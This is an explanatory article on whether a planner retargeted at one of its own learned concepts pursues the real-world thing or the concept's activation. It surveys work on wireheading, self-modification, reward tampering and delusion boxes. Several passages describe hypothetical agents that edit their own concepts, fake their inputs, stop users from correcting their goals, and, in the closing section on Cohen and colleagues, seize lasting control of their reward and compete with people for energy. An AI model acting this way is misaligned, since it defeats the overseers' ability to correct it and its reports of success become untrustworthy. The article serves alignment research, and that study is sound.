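# Whether a planner aimed at one of its own concepts pursues the thing in the world or the representation of it

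## The proposal to aim a planner at one of its own concepts

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. One proposal is based on the expectation that a capable system will form its own concepts, perhaps including a concept of what its designers care about, such as honesty or human welfare. Engineers would find that concept inside the system and connect it to the part that makes plans. They would not have to define the concept themselves or use rewards to train the system to pursue it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth named this proposal "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022).

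The proposal doesn't settle what the finished system would pursue. A concept inside a machine is a pattern of numbers that stands for something outside the machine. A planner connected to that pattern might try to bring about what the pattern stands for, or it might try to strongly activate the pattern itself. Fooling itself or altering its own mind could achieve the second goal as well as changing the world could. In that case, the proposal fails even if the engineers find exactly the concept they were looking for.

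### Planners, world models and concepts

A planner is the part of a system that searches over possible courses of action and picks the one that scores best. To score them, it needs predictions of what would follow from each, which come from the system's world model, a learned model of how the world is and how actions change it. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, described a minimal version of such a system. It has a set of possible high-level states of the world, a set of high-level actions, a way to predict the next state from the present state and an action, and a goal function. The system converts its input into one of the states, searches through the predicted consequences for a good plan, and carries out the plan's first step. The component that scores each plan is the evaluator, which some authors call a grader.

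A system never observes most of what its world model tracks. A camera supplies light intensities, from which the system infers that there is a vault, that its door is shut, and how many diamonds are behind it. The number of diamonds is a latent variable, which is a quantity in the world model that the system infers rather than observes directly. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, counts trees, rocks and cars among the latent variables of human world models. He also includes atoms, since even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video.

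A concept here is the internal representation a system uses to recognise and reason about a kind of thing. Researchers often look for a neural network's concepts as directions in the space of its neurons' values. *The Story So Far*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example of a network with three neurons, all starting at zero. A researcher gets the network to process cats in various contexts, averages each neuron's values and obtains 0.8, 0 and 0.35. The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate for the "cat direction". The concept's activation measures how strongly it is switched on, which depends on how far the network's current state extends along the arrow. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, so one state can lie partly along thousands of these directions at once.

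In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked in the language model Qwen3-8B for a direction that tracks how likely the model's current strategy is to succeed. Activation along the direction they found differs between answers in which the model expresses high and low confidence, and between correct and corrupted code. When they artificially raised the activation, the model corrected itself less. Raising it changed the sign that the work was going well, but not the quality of the work already done. No planner in that experiment was searching for ways to raise the activation, but the worry about the retargeting proposal is that a planner might do so.

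### Just Retarget the Search

Wentworth's proposal has three steps:

1. Identify the system's internal concept of whatever the designers want it to pursue.
2. Identify the system's internal search process, which is to say its planner.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that its target is the concept from step 1.

The third step is retargeting, which means setting the goal of a system's internal search directly, here to one of the system's own concepts. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a survey of research agendas in the field, describes it in programming terms. Some of the system's components work like a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The engineers replace calls to those components with calls to the users' values, expressed in abstractions the system already has.

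Wentworth lists human values, the user's intention, imitation of a human, and corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to let people correct or switch off the system) as possible targets. He guesses that user intention and imitation are easier to express in a system's internal terms than human values. He expects step 1 to involve composing the target in the system's own concept language more than selecting a ready-made concept. He also thinks engineers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is still only partly formed, so that a system with the wrong goal does not emerge first.

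A capable planner breaks problems into smaller ones. To get diamonds it must get a drill, and to get a drill it must get money, and it can run the same search on each of these. If the engineers aimed every search at the diamond concept, the system would never plan how to buy the drill. When Shah pressed him on this, Wentworth answered that only the outermost search should get the new target, and that it should stay free to call further searches for its subproblems.

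Alignment researchers usually divide their subject into two problems. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that is actually good, and inner alignment is getting the trained system to have that goal rather than another that happened to do well in training. The scheme attracts Wentworth because, he argues, if engineers can set the internal target by hand, inner alignment is solved outright and only outer alignment remains. He offers the bare scheme as a baseline and does not think it is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would be fatal. He adds that the system must cope with changes in its own picture of the world, or the target may stop being coherent.

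The claim about inner alignment is a problem because it depends on the unstated assumption that a search wired to a concept has the thing the concept represents as its goal. The two assumptions that Wentworth states himself come first.

The first is that "some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds". On this hypothesis, many different minds that learn in the same environment end up with much the same concepts, because the environment makes some summaries more useful than others. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) goes through the standard example, a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, nothing the observer knew at the start helps to predict the gas except its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, which collisions don't change. This holds for a human, an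 alien or a superintelligence, so all of them have reason to think about gases in terms of those few quantities. If human values or user intentions are at all like that, a trained system will have a concept for them that engineers could look for.

Researchers may find the concept hard to locate, and what they locate may be crude. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), also by Wentworth, considers existing methods that pick out a simple piece of a network's weights, treat it as a concept and edit it. He writes that these methods do not work robustly because each piece turns out to take part in several unrelated concepts. The researchers chose a convenient unit that the network does not use. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that training sharpens a representation only as far as the training objective requires, so a system could have a concept of what people care about that is still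 very fuzzy. A commenter on the 2025 update doubts that notions such as love and humour, which may depend on how human minds work, come naturally to an AI at all. Diamonds are a much easier case because they have a definite crystal structure that any chemist, human or otherwise, would have reason to notice. This makes them a good test of the retargeting idea, since the remaining difficulties cannot be blamed on a vague target.

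The second assumption is that training gives the system a general-purpose search that accepts many different goals as input. Here Wentworth relies on *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which argues that a sufficiently expressive network could learn to search through possible plans according to some objective, which would make it an optimizer separate from the training algorithm that produced it.

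Shah thinks this assumption will probably be false in the systems that matter. He argues that it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with weak evidence behind it. Search also takes more computation than rules of thumb. No system can look at 10^100 plans. It might look at ten, or a million, and then most of the intelligence lies in whatever proposed those plans, which a new target would not necessarily affect. Wentworth replied that search does not have to mean guessing and checking, and that there are general ways to generate good rules of thumb for many goals. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide. By the end of the exchange, Shah granted that a search that calls itself on subproblems was plausible and that he saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail there. He still expected real systems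 to be much more specialised.

If Shah is right, a given system may contain no search process to retarget, and Wentworth allows that such a system might not be very dangerous anyway. The question of what a planner aimed at a concept pursues would still arise, because engineers can write a search procedure by hand and give it a learned concept as its goal. At the end of December 2025, retargeting was still the last step of Wentworth's alignment plan, and the theory of natural abstraction, which has to come first, was still unfinished.

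### The pointers problem

Two years before he proposed retargeting, Wentworth described a problem that bears directly on it. In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by asking them to rank pictures from different possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in an obscure country. The pictures happen not to show it, so the person ranks that world as high as one without the genocide. An AI that relies on these rankings will conclude that people mainly want mass killings to stay out of the news.

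The person wanted there to be no genocide, whether or not anyone took pictures. People value the actual state of the world, not their own estimate of it, and tricking someone into thinking that things are fine does not make them fine. This seems to imply that the AI should ignore the estimates and pursue the real thing, but Wentworth argues that it is surprisingly hard to say what the real thing is.

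He makes it with a textbook model of a rational agent, which stands in for the human. The agent has a world model made up of variables X, linked by cause and effect, and a utility function u that takes the values of those variables and returns a number. It chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(a)]

that is, the utility it expects, according to its own model, if it does a. Nearly all the variables that matter to u are latent: other people's happiness, for instance, and not the light that reaches the agent's eyes from their faces, which would be the same if the smile were a grimace. Some of them the agent never works out at all. It can value the happiness of a stranger it will never meet or think about, because it only has to compute those parts of u that its actions affect.

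So the agent cares about the true values of the variables, and its estimates are only its best guesses at them. Yet the variables belong to its model, and some may have no counterpart in the world. Someone might value the happiness of ghosts, for example, when there are no ghosts. Wentworth concludes that talk of one's values "actually being satisfied" is, strictly speaking, a category mistake, although it is also exactly what everyone wants. What he calls the pointers problem is the task of specifying what in the environment, or in another world model, corresponds to the latent variables of a given model, if anything does, and then turning that correspondence into an objective an AI can have.

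He considers an obvious fix: instead of showing pictures, the AI could list the actions open to it and ask the person to rank them. This removes the incentive to produce pretty pictures, but the ranking is then only as good as the person's current understanding. People cannot foresee all of an action's consequences, and some actions are missing from their world model entirely, as genetic engineering would have been for premodern people.

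In that story, one mind holds the values and another does the planning. Retargeting puts both in the same system. The engineers still have to check that the system's concept matches what they mean, but after that the planner doesn't have to translate from a second world model, because the concept is part of the same system that predicts the consequences of its plans. The relation between the concept and the world still matters, because the score of a plan has to be a number that the system computes. Telling the engineers to aim the search at the diamond concept is not enough, since that could refer to at least three different numbers.

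### Three plans for a planner that seeks diamonds

Suppose engineers have aimed a planner at its diamond concept, and the planner is comparing three plans: mining diamonds, manufacturing glass stones that the concept misclassifies as diamonds, and editing the concept so that it always fires. The figures below are made up for illustration. They give the concept's activation on a scale where an accurate concept would register 1 for every diamond.

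| Plan | Real diamonds | Present concept's reading of the imagined outcome | Predicted later activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine for diamonds | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Make glass stones | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Edit the concept so that it always fires | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the last row, the system imagines the result of the edit while it is still planning. The imagined scene contains no stones and a machine with an altered concept. The system evaluates this scene with its current, unedited concept and correctly finds no diamonds. After the edit, the altered concept will fire at 10.

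In the scoring rules, p is a plan, D is the number of diamonds there will really be, and w(p) is the outcome the world model predicts for the plan. C₀ is the concept at the time of planning, C₁ is the concept after the system has carried out the plan, and s₁ is what the system will then perceive. E is the expected value.

- The real-diamonds rule: score(p) = E[D | p]
- The present-reading rule: score(p) = C₀(w(p))
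- The later-activation rule: score(p) = E[C₁(s₁) | p]

Under the real-diamonds rule, mining scores highest, with 6 against 0 for both the glass stones and the edit. Under the present-reading rule, the glass stones score highest, with 9 against 6 for mining and 0 for the edit. Under the later-activation rule, the edit scores highest, with 10 against 9 for the glass stones and 6 for mining.

The formulas also show how a planner can exploit each rule. Under the later-activation rule, a planner can raise its score by changing s₁, the things it will perceive, or C₁, the concept it will use to perceive them. The edit changes C₁. It is a self-edit, an action by which a system changes its own concepts, goals or other cognition. It is also a clear case of wireheading, which means securing the signal that normally indicates success without securing the success. Under the present-reading rule, the planner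 gains nothing by changing C₁, because C₁ does not appear in the score. But it can still search for outcomes that C₀ misclassifies, such as the glass stones. A plan that scores well because the system's own concept misclassifies the outcome is a self-deceiving plan.

The real-diamonds rule looks like the right choice, but it is harder to build than its formula makes it look. The planner has to compute the expected value from its own world model, so that model needs a variable for the number of diamonds that stays at 0 for the glass plan while the concept's output is 9. This is possible if, for example, the model records that the stones came out of a furnace and the concept responds only to their sparkle. If the system can identify diamonds only through the concept, it is much less clear where the separate variable would come from.

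In many situations, nobody could tell the rules apart by watching the planner. Without the edit, the later-activation rule picks glass, just as the present-reading rule does. Without the glass as well, all three rules pick mining. If the concept were better and gave the glass stones 5, the present-reading rule would also pick mining, although the concept would still be wrong by 5. Wentworth's 2023 plan includes a general result that covers this. If an objective is never off by more than ε, the option that maximises it falls short of the truly best option by at most 2ε. For the diamond planner, let p be the plan it chooses under the present-reading rule and q the plan that yields the most diamonds. The real value of p is at least its reading minus ε, the reading of p is at least that of q because the planner chose p, and the reading of q is at least its real value minus ε. A concept that is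 slightly wrong everywhere therefore does little harm, but one that is accurate on most plans can do a lot of harm if it is badly wrong on a few that the planner can find. In the table, the reading is exact for mining and the edit but off by 9 for glass, so ε must be at least 9, which makes the guarantee useless.

People who argue about retargeting often ask whether the planner's goal refers to the world or to something in the planner's head. That question separates the later-activation rule from the other two well enough, but it does not separate the real-diamonds rule from the present-reading rule. Both of these score a plan by what ends up in the vault and give the self-edit 0, so one could say of either that its goal refers to the world. But the real-diamonds rule fills the vault with diamonds, while the present-reading rule fills it with glass. Showing that a planner would refuse to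 tamper with its own concept therefore rules out the later-activation rule, but does not show that the planner would get any diamonds. Evidence that glass would fool the planner also does not show that it is after the activation for its own sake.

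## The view that the planner pursues the represented state of affairs

A planner aimed at its diamond concept may discover that it could rewrite the concept. The main reason to expect it to leave the concept alone is that it must evaluate the edit before making it, using the unedited concept. On this view, the planner pursues the represented state of affairs, here diamonds in the vault, and uses the concept only to recognise them.

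Some early writing on advanced AI assumed this view. In a footnote, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside reinforcement learning agents, which learn to maximise a reward signal and may hijack it. It instead considers an AI with a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs", and cites Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard, who had each described how such a system might work.

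### Judging the edit with the unedited concept

In the earlier comparison of three plans, the unedited concept gave the edit a score of 0 on its immediate result. The later consequences count against it too. Suppose the planner could mine six diamonds a year for ten years. Its deliberation about the edit goes as follows:

1. The world model predicts what the edited machine will do. Every plan now gets the same high score, so the machine has no reason to mine, and the vault stays empty for the whole decade.
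2. The evaluator applies the unedited concept to each of the predicted years and counts no diamonds in any of them.
3. The planner compares this total of 0 with the 60 diamonds it expects from mining, and it mines.

The first step shows that the edit would leave the planner with fewer diamonds. Even if the planner could make the edit without interrupting this year's mining, it would still lose the 54 diamonds of the following nine years. So it has a reason to protect its concept from accidental damage as well.

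The writer Brian Tomasik (2014) thinks that whether an agent wireheads depends on whether it scores an action with the utility function it has beforehand or the one it will have afterwards. He compares this to a modified version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would make you believe that you, your family and the world were all perfectly happy. Anyone inside would be content, but people judge the machine before they get in, and by the values they hold then, entering is bad because it would leave nobody to look after their children.

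Tomasik concludes that capable agents would often decline to wirehead. Simple agents mostly don't know how, although they can do it by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. More capable agents would know how but would also foresee the harm. They could still wirehead by mistake, for instance by updating their beliefs badly or failing to notice that a self-edit would corrupt their goals. He calls the argument speculative and mentions that he has heard of real AI systems that wireheaded themselves.

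The post *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that plans by simulating the future, as the Go program AlphaGo does. The agent can take an action that will trigger a very strong reward signal. Its world model predicts that the signal will repeatedly reinforce whatever led to the action, until the updates effectively erase the agent's mind. That future would be bad for all of the agent's present goals, so the search rates the action as a blunder.

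The post still holds that the agent optimises what its model predicts rather than something in the real world, and that it might notice a gap between the model and reality without caring about it. The same reasoning could even lead it to refuse to repair a faulty model. An agent can therefore turn down wireheading for the reason Tomasik gives and still not be pursuing real diamonds.

### Utility computed from a model of the environment

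Hibbard gave a formal version of the view in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He was responding to an argument that reinforcement learning agents, which compute utility from what they observe, would use a "delusion box", a device that lets them choose their own observations. Hibbard proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the environment's state according to that model.

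He got the idea from his own motives. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his mental model of the dogs, not on anything he can currently see or hear. Because he cares about the dogs, he avoids delusions that would make the model wrong.

In the formal version, the agent has a history h of its actions and observations, and q is the model that best explains that history. The model has hidden variables, so many different hidden histories z may be compatible with h. The utility of h is

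u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

that is, the average utility of the possible hidden histories, weighted by how probable each one is. For the diamond planner, z would include what is in the vault.

Hibbard's first example is a world with three switches, s, r and v, which follow a repeating sequence except that s takes the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent normally sees s and v but never r, and it can override both readings with values it chooses. Its utility is 1 when it guesses r correctly and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is the probability that its guess is right. With the override on, each step brings another 1% chance of a disturbance that the agent won't see, which makes its guesses worse, so it leaves the override off. In the second example, the agent has to predict a switch that takes a random value at every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. Its expected utility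 is 0.875 per step if it keeps watching, but falls to 0.5 in the long run if it keeps the override on.

The first example also shows how an agent could learn to distinguish the world from its own readings. During training, the agent turns the override on and then off. The readings then usually resume the sequence at the point it would have reached without the override. The sequence must have continued in something other than the readings, so the shortest model that fits the data has separate variables for the switches. The utility function can then refer to one of those variables.

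Hibbard acknowledges that two examples prove nothing about agents in general. His agents avoid the override because they need the information it would block, which is a fairly narrow reason. An agent that had fully learned a deterministic world would place no value on continuing to observe it. Another difficulty is that designers have to say what the utility function is about before the agent has learned its model. If they want John Smith to be healthy, they have to supply a description or pictures of him and hope the agent matches these to the right part of its model. Retargeting would help, because the engineers could inspect a finished model and pick out the variable themselves.

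Hibbard's note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) explains why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife, and he values both now. He adds that the agent's model has to be accurate, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

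Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) also objects to agents that maximise expected reward, but its proposal doesn't require designers to know the right utility function in advance. Dewey's agent, a value learner, has many candidate utility functions and a rule that gives each a probability based on what the agent has done and observed. It scores a possible future using the probabilities that the candidates would have by then. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to bring a customer a sandwich and can fly to their home or their workplace. If the drone would learn on the way that the customer had gone home, it scores that future by whether the sandwich reaches the home.

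Dewey's agent scores plans using the rule it has while planning for getting from evidence to goals, so rewriting that rule wouldn't raise the score. This removes one reason to tamper and distinguishes the design from the later-activation rule, although the goal that counts is one the agent will only arrive at later. The agent could still benefit from steering towards evidence that favours an easy goal, so it may have another reason to tamper.

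### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Hibbard also proved that an agent would not change its own utility function, assuming it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) dropped that assumption in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and studied how the result depends on how the agent values the future.

In their model, each action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other sets the utility function or the policy that the agent will use at the next step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the history so far. The agent can make any such change at any time. This exaggerates what a real system could do, but it means that a proof of good behaviour also covers systems with fewer opportunities. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, reduces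 the weight of each later step. The paper compares three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, and predicts its later actions as if its present policy would go on choosing them.
- A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts that its later actions will come from whatever policy it has by then.

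To illustrate the difference, suppose mining is worth 0.6 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so that mining forever is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The planner will mine at this step in any case. It can either keep its utility function or replace it with one that always returns 1, after which it will do nothing.

| Agent | Score for keeping the utility function | Score for replacing it |
|---|---|---|
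| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |

By the original utility function, the replacement is really worth 0.6, whichever agent makes it.

The paper proves a theorem for each row. For the hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to install a utility function that returns 1 for everything, since this gives the largest possible total, 1 / (1 − γ). The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it reset its utility function by typing a command. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back. In the worst case, according to the paper, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its high scores.

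The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification, so it may damage itself without any motive to do so.

If the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by the original utility function in every situation that actually comes about. The proof shows, step by step, that an agent that has acted optimally so far will not install a policy that would act worse after some possible observation, because installing it would score lower than keeping the present one. The chess agent would leave the command alone because it would foresee that its altered self would play worse chess.

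The paper describes it as nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, because it measures performance by the same quantity that a realistic agent maximises. The assumptions are therefore as important as the theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what its self-modifications will do and optimises perfectly. It also assumes that the agent's utility functions, and its beliefs about what it will observe next, do not depend on which modifications it has made.

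*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) relaxed the last assumption and found that imperfect optimisation can make an agent's alignment deteriorate exponentially through self-modification. Inaccurate knowledge did not have this effect in the paper's model. Discounting helps show how small errors could grow. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a loss 20 steps away counts for about an eighth as much as the same loss today, so an agent that overlooks small losses could accept an edit whose eventual harm was about eight times as large as any it would overlook now.

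The theorem about realistic agents also does not rule out tampering with the input to the utility function. The chess agent won't reset its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins. Hibbard's proposal addresses this kind of behaviour, since a good model would still represent the game as lost.

The later-activation rule makes the diamond planner a hedonistic agent. The real-diamonds rule and the present-reading rule both judge the future by the present goal, so under either rule the planner is a realistic agent if it also foresees how its edited self would act. The theorem takes the original utility function as given, so it protects a goal equally well whether or not that goal counts glass stones as diamonds.

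### Whether the planner protects its goal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later turned the idea into a design principle for reinforcement learning. A standard agent at time k tries to maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times t, where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the setting of the reward function at that time. Under "current reward function optimization", the agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead, which means it simulates the future and scores all of it with the reward function it has now. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues credit the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber as perhaps the first to run into the problem. He proposed this approach for programs that could rewrite any part of their own code.

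The new rule can make an agent undo its own work. If the reward function switches from rewarding rocks to rewarding diamonds at midday, the agent may spend the morning moving rocks into a goal area and the afternoon clearing them out. The agent can take the change into account when it plans, expecting its later self to pursue the later goal, or it can ignore the change and plan as though its present goal would control all of its future actions.

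The authors compare these in a small grid world. The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. Elsewhere there are tiles that let the agent change the reward settings itself. The optimal behaviour differs as follows:

- A standard agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and then collects both.
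- An agent that takes later changes of goal into account avoids both the user and the tiles, and collects rocks.
- An agent that ignores later changes neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles. It gets corrected and collects diamonds.

If engineers retarget a planner to a slightly wrong concept, and the planner takes later changes to its goal into account, it will have a reason to protect that goal and stop them from fixing the mistake. The 2016 paper listed this among the drawbacks of realistic agents. It added that an agent still learning its values might modify itself to stop learning.

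A planner that ignores later changes of goal has no reason to resist the engineers, but it has no reason to protect itself either. It resembles the ignorant agent of the 2016 paper, whose indifference was a danger because the agent could damage itself by accident. Here the indifference is useful because people can correct the planner. The authors say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. For a concept that engineers have only just located in a neural network, letting them change it seems more important.

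These results also require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people could read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The reward must depend only on the state of the world, not on later settings of the reward function. An agent that takes later changes into account also needs a reward function that carries no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise it might change the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

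*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a non-technical account by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes an experiment with a similar grid world. The agent is initially rewarded for collecting diamonds, but there are more rocks than diamonds, and it can push a word to change which of them earns reward. A standard agent quickly learned to push the word and collect rocks. An agent that used the current reward function did not tamper. It earned less reward than the standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds.

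This supports the claim that changing the scoring rule can remove the incentive to tamper. But the researchers gave the agent access to its reward description and trained it to predict the numbers of rocks and diamonds in the goal area separately. The agent did not have to work out what counted as a diamond, whereas a retargeted planner has only its own learned concept for deciding that.

### What a retargeted planner would need

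The argument against self-edits works only if a retargeted planner scores plans with its present goal, its world model represents the edit correctly, and its goal is a variable for diamonds rather than one for its own activation.

Engineers who write the search themselves can make sure that it uses the present goal by keeping the concept as it is at the time of planning and applying it to every predicted outcome. But the instruction to aim the search at the concept doesn't by itself rule out the later-activation rule. Engineers also can't count on ordinary learning methods to make an agent use its present goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that some common kinds of reinforcement learning agent violate the assumptions behind the argument that agents preserve their goals. One kind is the model-free agent, which learns what to do without a model of the world.

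A planner with a world model can still have a version of this problem. A search that looks ten steps ahead often relies on a learned estimate of how well things will go after that. If engineers train the estimate on recorded activations, and some were recorded after a successful edit, the estimate will be higher for plans that lead to such an edit, no matter how the planner scores the first ten steps.

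If the search itself emerged from training, the engineers would have to find out how it scores plans before relying on the argument, and they could not simply deduce this from the training process. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would still be an important advance.

Retargeting does not make the world model represent the edit correctly. In the planner's past experience, high activation of the diamond concept has nearly always coincided with the presence of diamonds. A model that learned only this correlation might predict that the edit will result in diamonds being present, because the concept will be active. The unedited concept would then give the plan a high score. To avoid this error, the model has to represent that the edit causes the activation directly and puts no diamonds in the vault.

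It also has to represent the planner, including how its choices will change after the edit. Standard theories of ideal agents leave this out because they treat the agent as separate from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a framework in which agents predict both their own actions and what they will perceive, and are uncertain about themselves as well as the world. A planner without such a self-model could accept an edit that came with a useful plan, because it would expect to keep mining afterwards.

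Further learning can also change what the goal refers to. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent whose reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input, which is close to what retargeting would build. One world model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the old format would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. Engineers who let a retargeted system keep learning would have to check that the target concept still meant the same thing.

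Whether the goal is a variable for diamonds depends on what the engineers found when they looked for the concept. On ordinary data, "there are diamonds here" and "my diamond concept is active" are true at the same times, so an internal variable that tracks diamonds perfectly in every test could represent either. To tell which it represents, the engineers would need cases where the two differ, such as diamonds the system knows about only from a shipping record, or an activation the engineers have raised artificially. The system may need such cases too, because if its concept had never misfired, it might have no reason to represent diamonds and its own activation separately. Hibbard's agent learned separate variables for the switches and its readings because it had tried the override and seen the sequence resume.

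If the engineers pick the activation variable by mistake, the planner can judge the edit by its present goal, predict the consequences perfectly, including the empty vault, and still give the edit a score of 10, because its present goal is a high activation. It would also have a reason to protect that goal from anyone who tried to change it. If the engineers pick the variable for diamonds and the other conditions hold, the planner will refuse the edit.

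## The view that the planner pursues the internal signal

A planner whose goal concerns what it will perceive can deceive itself even if it judges every plan by its present goal and refuses to edit that goal. Ring and Orseau argued this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using a thought experiment about agents that control their own inputs. Their argument gives some initial support to the view that a planner aimed at its diamond concept would pursue the concept's activation instead of diamonds.

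### The delusion box

In Ring and Orseau's setup, every observation passes through a device they call the delusion box before it reaches the agent. The box runs a program on the observation and gives the agent the output. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with its own program at any step. The box stands for anything a real agent could use to alter its inputs, such as the hardware that delivers its reward.

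The agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable world that fits its history of actions and observations, weights each by its prior probability, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Ring and Orseau give it four different utility functions:

- The reinforcement-learning agent reads a reward between 0 and 1 off each observation. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
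- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations satisfy a goal, and it prefers to get there early. It programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent gets more utility the more candidate worlds it rules out. It does not keep using the box.

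The agents do not have to be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because the reward will be 1 if the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent could get a perfect reward in a world without a box. So the agent will start using the box, at the latest, when P rises above 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.6, this threshold is about 71%.

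The threshold can be much lower for the goal-seeking agent, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the agent will use the box once P is above 1/128.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from observations it generates itself. They can help it establish that its world contains a delusion box, but not which of the many such worlds it is in. To find that out, it has to receive the real observations unaltered. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They recommend this design for advanced AI, although such an agent would collect diamonds only if it could learn something from them.

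The goal-seeking agent most resembles a planner aimed at a concept, because it scores the whole future with a utility function that never changes. In the notation of the three scoring rules, such a diamond planner would score a plan by E[C₀(s₁) | p], the expected score that its present concept would give to what the system later perceives. It would not edit its concept, but it would readily hang a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, since the theorems about self-modification do not rule out tampering with the input.

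Ring and Orseau conclude that all their agents except the knowledge-seeking one are interested only in "some inner value". But they defined those agents' utility functions over observations. Hibbard responded by computing utility from a model of the environment instead. The delusion box therefore shows what can happen if a planner scores its future inputs, but not whether a retargeted planner would score them.

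Ring and Orseau also show that a self-deceiving agent need not be passive. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it can still see its surroundings. When the environment can rewrite the agent's code, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent, under some simplifying conditions, behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, because only a rewrite could interrupt its reward. The goal-seeking agent has to fake its observations, which blinds it to danger, so it might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

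### The argument that the reward signal becomes the goal

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent that has to learn what its reward depends on will probably end up maximising the reward signal it receives as input. Cohen explained the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

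Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. This assumes away the problem of measuring goodness. A camera films the display, a program reads the number off the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. At least two hypotheses about the reward fit everything the agent has experienced:

- On the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box.
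- On the proximal model, the reward equals the number the camera sees.

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two models have made the same predictions, so past data cannot favour either. But the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number that the camera sees.

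The argument has six assumptions:

1. A very advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what might earn reward in each game.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information when the information is worth the cost.
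3. The agent does not start out thinking that the distal model is far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments that could distinguish the models are cheap.
5. An agent with enough possible actions could probably find a way to take lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents, including people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

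The first four assumptions are enough to conclude that the agent will pursue the signal. The other two explain why this would be dangerous. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

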